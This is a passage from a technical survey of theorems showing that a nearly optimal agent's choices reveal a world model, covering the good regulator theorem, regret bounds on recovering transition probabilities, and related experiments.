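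Agreement may also not be enough for two agents to act well together. In the electronic mail game at e = 0.01, Alice's and Bob's probabilities for state b are within 0.01 of each other unless the first message gets lost, which happens in 0.49% of plays. They therefore meet Nayebi's criterion with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.005, yet in Rubinstein's equilibrium they never choose B. Nayebi points out that an objective can also record which action is best, so that agents agree on actions as well as facts. That works when the best action depends only on the state of the task, but in this game each player's best action also depends on what the other is about to do.

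## World models inside agents that are nearly optimal

To act well in the electronic mail game, each player has to predict the other. An agent with many goals has to predict far more, so it seems to need a *world model*, meaning knowledge of how its surroundings respond to its actions. Two theorems from researchers at Google DeepMind support this idea. Both show that an observer can work out how the world behaves from an agent's choices alone, with a stated bound on the error when the agent is imperfect.

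### The good regulator theorem

An older theorem appears to establish the same thing. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) studied a regulator that responds to the state of a system. The state and the response together determine an outcome, and regulation succeeds when the outcome has the lowest possible entropy. They proved that the simplest successful regulator always responds to a given state in the same way.

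Suppose the regulator sometimes causes one outcome and sometimes another in the same state. Shifting probability towards whichever of the two is more common overall would lower the entropy, so this regulator is not optimal. An optimal regulator's responses in any one state must therefore all lead to the same outcome, and it can keep just one of them without raising the entropy. The regulator is then a function from states to responses, which Conant and Ashby call a model of the system.

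This function need not contain any knowledge of the system, since it can be constant, as Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models*. If closing a valve gives the same outcome in every state, a regulator that always closes it is optimal. Low entropy need not be desirable either, since a thermostat that always kept a room at 50°C would count as perfect. Conant and Ashby noted that other regulators can do equally well without being models, but are needlessly complex. Their theorem shows that random responses bring no benefit. It does not show that a good regulator must contain knowledge of the system, and it does not cover regulators that are only nearly optimal.

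### Agents that adapt to changes in their environment

A *causal model* records which variables in an environment directly influence which others, and with what probabilities. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an observer can recover this model exactly from the decisions of an agent with zero *regret*. Regret is the difference between the best achievable expected utility and the agent's own. The agent must decide optimally after any change that resets or transforms single variables, and after any random mixture of such changes.

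For example, suppose an agent bets on whether a machine will fail and earns 1 if it is right. The machine fails with probability 0.2, so the agent bets that it will keep working. Now suppose someone sabotages the machine with probability q, and the agent knows q. The probability of failure becomes q + 0.2(1 − q), which passes one half at q = 0.375. An observer who sees a perfect agent switch its bet at that point can solve for the original probability of failure and get 0.2.

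An agent with a regret of up to 0.05 can bet either way when the probability of failure is between 0.475 and 0.525. The observer's estimate may then be wrong by about 0.04. To test whether overheating causes failures, the observer would repeat the exercise with the machine forced to run hot and then cold. If each estimate can be wrong by 0.04, an effect smaller than about 0.08 may go undetected.

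Richens and Everitt proved that this holds generally. The error in the recovered probabilities is zero at zero regret and grows linearly with regret when regret is small, although the recovered model may omit weak causal links. Conversely, they proved that anyone with a slightly wrong causal model can find policies whose regret grows linearly with the model's error.

The size of the error depends on the stakes, however. If the bet on the machine pays only 0.1, a regret of 0.05 lets the agent bet either way whenever the probability of failure is between 0.25 and 0.75. If it pays 0.05 or less, the agent's bets may reveal nothing about that probability. The theorem holds for "almost all" environments, excluding degenerate cases in which a variable has no effect on expected utility. Close to such a case, the linear bound is useful only when regret is very small, so convergence is not uniform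 over environments.

The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the environment. This is true of prediction and classification, but not of most problems in which an agent acts over several steps.

### Reading probabilities from choices

Richens and colleagues removed that restriction in 2025. They consider environments with finitely many states, where the agent can see the current state and can reach any state from any other. Each action leads to the next state with a fixed probability, and a world model is an estimate of these transition probabilities. The observer knows the agent's goals and infers the transitions, whereas inverse reinforcement learning takes the transitions as known.

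A goal is a sequence of steps, such as eventually reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a set of alternative sequences. Its *depth* is the number of steps in the longest sequence. The agent has regret of at most d if, for every goal of depth up to n, its probability of success is at least (1 − d) times the best possible. Regret is now measured as a share of the best possible probability of success rather than as an amount of utility.

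Let p be the unknown probability that a given action in a given state has a given result. The observer gives the agent a goal it can meet in two ways. It can begin with one action and then get this result at most k times in N tries, or begin with a different action and get the result more than k times. Its first action commits it to one of these alternatives. The agent can always return for another try and has no deadline, so its best chance of achieving either alternative is a binomial probability. As the observer raises k from zero, a perfect agent switches from "more than k" to "at most k" when k reaches the median number of times the result occurs in N tries.

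With p = 0.3 and ten tries, the probability of at most two successes is 0.38 and that of at most three is 0.65, so a perfect agent switches at k = 3. It also switches there for any other p between about 0.26 and 0.36, so the observer cannot determine p exactly, even from a perfect agent.

Each try adds two steps to the sequence and the first action adds one, so n = 2N + 1. Richens and colleagues proved that the observer's error is at most

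√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − d))).

The table gives this bound for p = 1/2, where it is largest.

| Depth n | d = 0 | d = 0.1 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.224 | 0.236 | 0.316 | 0.707 |
| 101 | 0.071 | 0.075 | 0.100 | 0.224 |
| 1,001 | 0.022 | 0.024 | 0.032 | 0.071 |
| 10,001 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.022 |

### More depth or less regret

If n grows while d stays fixed at any value below one, the error goes to zero. The number of successes in N tries typically varies by about √(Np(1 − p)). With fixed regret, the agent can misplace its switch by up to a fixed multiple of this amount, so the error, after dividing by N, shrinks as 1/√N. Even the behavior of an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best success rate at every depth therefore determines the transition probabilities in the limit.

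If d goes to zero while n stays fixed, some error remains. In the example with ten tries, choosing the wrong alternative at k = 2 or k = 3 gives a regret of at least 0.38. Any deterministic agent with lower regret makes the same choices as a perfect one, so reducing its regret further gives the observer no new information. For moderate values of p, the remaining uncertainty is about 1/(n − 1) in either direction. This is much smaller than the bound in the table, which is loose when regret is low. For small d and large n, Richens and colleagues give a sharper rate, with terms of order d/√n and 1/n.

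The bound is uniform over transition probabilities p for absolute error, but not for error relative to p. Suppose an action leads to disaster one time in a thousand. A perfect agent's choices are consistent with p = 0 until the observer asks about at least 693 tries, which corresponds to a depth of 1,387. At any fixed depth, some risks are too rare to affect the agent's choices.

The goals also affect which limit works. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, have the agent choose between exactly r successes and exactly r + 1. For d below one half, the error in N tries is at most

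1/(2(N + 1)(1 − 2d)) + d × p(1 − p)/(1 − 2d).

The second term does not shrink as N grows. Neighbouring counts have almost the same probability over a wide range, so an agent with a regret of 10% can misplace its switch by an amount proportional to N instead of √N. With p = 0.3 and d = 0.1, this method has an error bound of 0.039 after 50 tries, compared with 0.068 for the original method. After 10,000 tries, this method's bound is 0.026 and the original's is 0.005. Exact counts are therefore better for shallow goals, but removing the error requires both more depth and less regret.

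### Agents that plan one step

The original bound provides no useful information at a depth of one. Richens and colleagues proved that no method could get a better bound from the agent's choices. If an agent's goals concern only the next state, its choices place no limit on any transition probability, even if it is optimal.

The proof uses a tie between actions. If every action in a state has the same effect, then every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are, so an observer cannot rule out any value of p. Excluding these degenerate ties helps very little. Even if the better of two actions always had a probability of success at least 0.1 higher than the other's, the observer would learn only that the better action's probability is at least 0.1 and the other's is at most 0.9.

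An agent with a single long-term goal reveals more, though still not much. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) assume that all transition probabilities are equally likely beforehand. They prove that an optimal policy for one reward then carries exactly S log₂ A bits of information about the environment, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. With 20 states and five actions, this is about 46 bits, while a full description of the environment requires 1,900 probabilities. The strong conclusions of the 2025 theorem therefore depend on the agent having many goals, and Harwood and colleagues consider the goals used in that theorem unnatural.

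### The experiments

Richens and colleagues tested the extraction on a random environment with 20 states and five actions, in which each action had at most five possible results. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, from 500 to 10,000 random steps. The table gives the average error in the extracted probabilities.

| Maximum goal depth | 500 training steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
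|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely on some goals, so its worst-case regret was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The extraction still worked, and its error shrank roughly as 1/√n, where n is the greatest depth at which an agent's average regret was at most 0.04.

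But for a given agent, asking about deeper goals soon stopped helping. After 10,000 steps, an agent has tried each action in each state about 100 times. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries gives an average error of about 0.032, almost exactly where the last column levels off, so the remaining error probably comes from the agent's own estimates. The theorem holds d fixed as n grows, but a fixed agent's regret rises with depth.

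These agents also had explicit world models, which they used for planning. The extraction algorithm received only their choices, so the experiment shows that it can recover an existing model from behavior. The experiment does not test whether agents trained without an explicit model acquire one.

### How strong the regret assumption is

Suppose an agent always chooses the likelier alternative but has a 1% chance of getting stuck before each try. Its success rate is 0.99ᴺ times the best possible, so its regret is about 0.10 for ten tries, 0.63 for a hundred and 0.99996 for a thousand. At p = 1/2, the bound on the observer's error is 0.17 for ten tries, 0.083 for a hundred and above 1 for a thousand. But the agent's first actions are still perfect, and the observer can use them to estimate p more precisely as N grows. So low regret at great depth is sufficient for recovering the model but not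 necessary.

Lu and colleagues argue that no imperfect agent can keep its regret below a fixed level at every depth. Their proof covers only deterministic agents that ignore their history. If the stated goal stays the same, such an agent already fails at a depth of two, because it cannot take one action in a state and a different one when it returns. An agent with memory could in principle be perfect on every goal except one, and only slightly worse on that one. Small errors accumulate over many steps, which is a better reason to doubt that imperfect agents can keep their regret below a fixed level at every depth.

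They propose to certify an agent one transition at a time, using only goals that depend on that transition. This suits real agents, which tend to be reliable in some situations and not in others. They also prove that, outside the certified goals, an agent's behaviour does not determine the true model. But their certification algorithm takes the true transition probability as an input and checks whether the agent's choices are consistent with it, so it can test an agent in a known environment but cannot certify what the agent knows about an unknown one.

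In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) replaces the worst case with an average over goals and allows the agent to choose at random. One version of the bound on the average error is about 1.73/√N plus 1.5 times the average regret, ignoring smaller terms. With an average regret of 0.05, the bound never falls below 0.075, however deep the goals are. Some error must remain because an agent with this average regret could know nothing about one transition in twenty. Under this more realistic assumption about competence, greater depth alone is no longer guaranteed to eliminate the error.

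The result also requires a tighter bound on regret when the agent can choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves that the error still shrinks as 1/√N if d is below one half. The argument fails at d = 1/2 because an agent that picks between the two alternatives by tossing a coin achieves at least half the best success rate without knowing anything about p. A deterministic agent cannot randomize, so the original theorem holds for any d below one.

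Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for deterministic agents. The observer asks the agent to choose between r successes in a row and s failures in a row. With p = 0.3, a perfect agent prefers 29 successes to 100 failures, but prefers 100 failures to 30 successes. These choices place p between 0.297 and 0.302, and an agent with d = 0.1 makes the same choices. The error shrinks as log n/n, faster than in the original theorem.

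The probability of 100 failures in a row is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶, so nobody could confirm by counting successes that an agent achieves 90% of the best possible rate on such a goal. Richens and colleagues used goals of this kind in their experiments, but they could calculate the regret because they had generated the environment themselves. In an unfamiliar environment, an observer would have to assume that the agent is competent.

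### Whether the model is inside the agent

Richens and colleagues conclude that every path to general agents requires learning a world model. They add that their theorem concerns information encoded in the policy and does not show that the agent uses a model to plan. Since the agent's internal workings produce its policy, they must contain this information, but it could be spread across the answers to many separate goals.

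For instance, an agent might store, for each transition, only the value of k at which it switches. This table is a rough list of transition probabilities, because the goals are in effect questions about whether p exceeds a series of thresholds. The theorem is therefore less surprising than its title suggests. It shows that an agent that can answer all these questions has the information in a world model, but not whether more ordinary tasks require the same information.

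The agent also has to commit with its first action. If it could try the transition a thousand times before choosing an alternative, it could do well without prior knowledge of p. A system that learns during a task may therefore be competent without a world model at the start.

Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that cannot see the state. Even if all states look identical, a nearly optimal agent's first choice reveals the transition probabilities. After that choice, the agent can move at random, because it has no deadline and will eventually make all the required tries by chance. It can even achieve a goal without knowing it. Cifuentes notes that the result no longer holds if the goals refer to what the agent observes instead of the hidden state, and that it might also fail if the agent has a deadline.

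Nayebi avoids hidden states by having the agent bet on future observations. A perfect agent's even-odds bets reveal only whether an event is more likely than not. If the agent instead compares the event with K lotteries that have different chances of winning, the average squared error in the recovered probability is at most twice the average regret plus 1/(4K²). With ten lotteries and an average regret of 0.01, this bound is 0.0225, or a typical error of 0.15. Adding more lotteries cannot reduce the bound on the typical error below about 0.14 unless the regret also falls. Nayebi also proves that an agent with low regret must remember any difference between two histories that would reverse a confident bet. This result constrains the agent's internal state, but not how it stores the difference.

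The extracted model can differ from the agent's own beliefs. If the observer assumes that the agent is nearly optimal according to its own model, rather than in the real world, the same procedure recovers that model, including its mistakes. Richens and colleagues point out that this version assumes the agent has a model. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) avoids this assumption by treating the model as an observer's interpretation of the agent. It proves that whenever an agent can perform a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to what it senses. This applies even to simple systems with no apparent model inside them.
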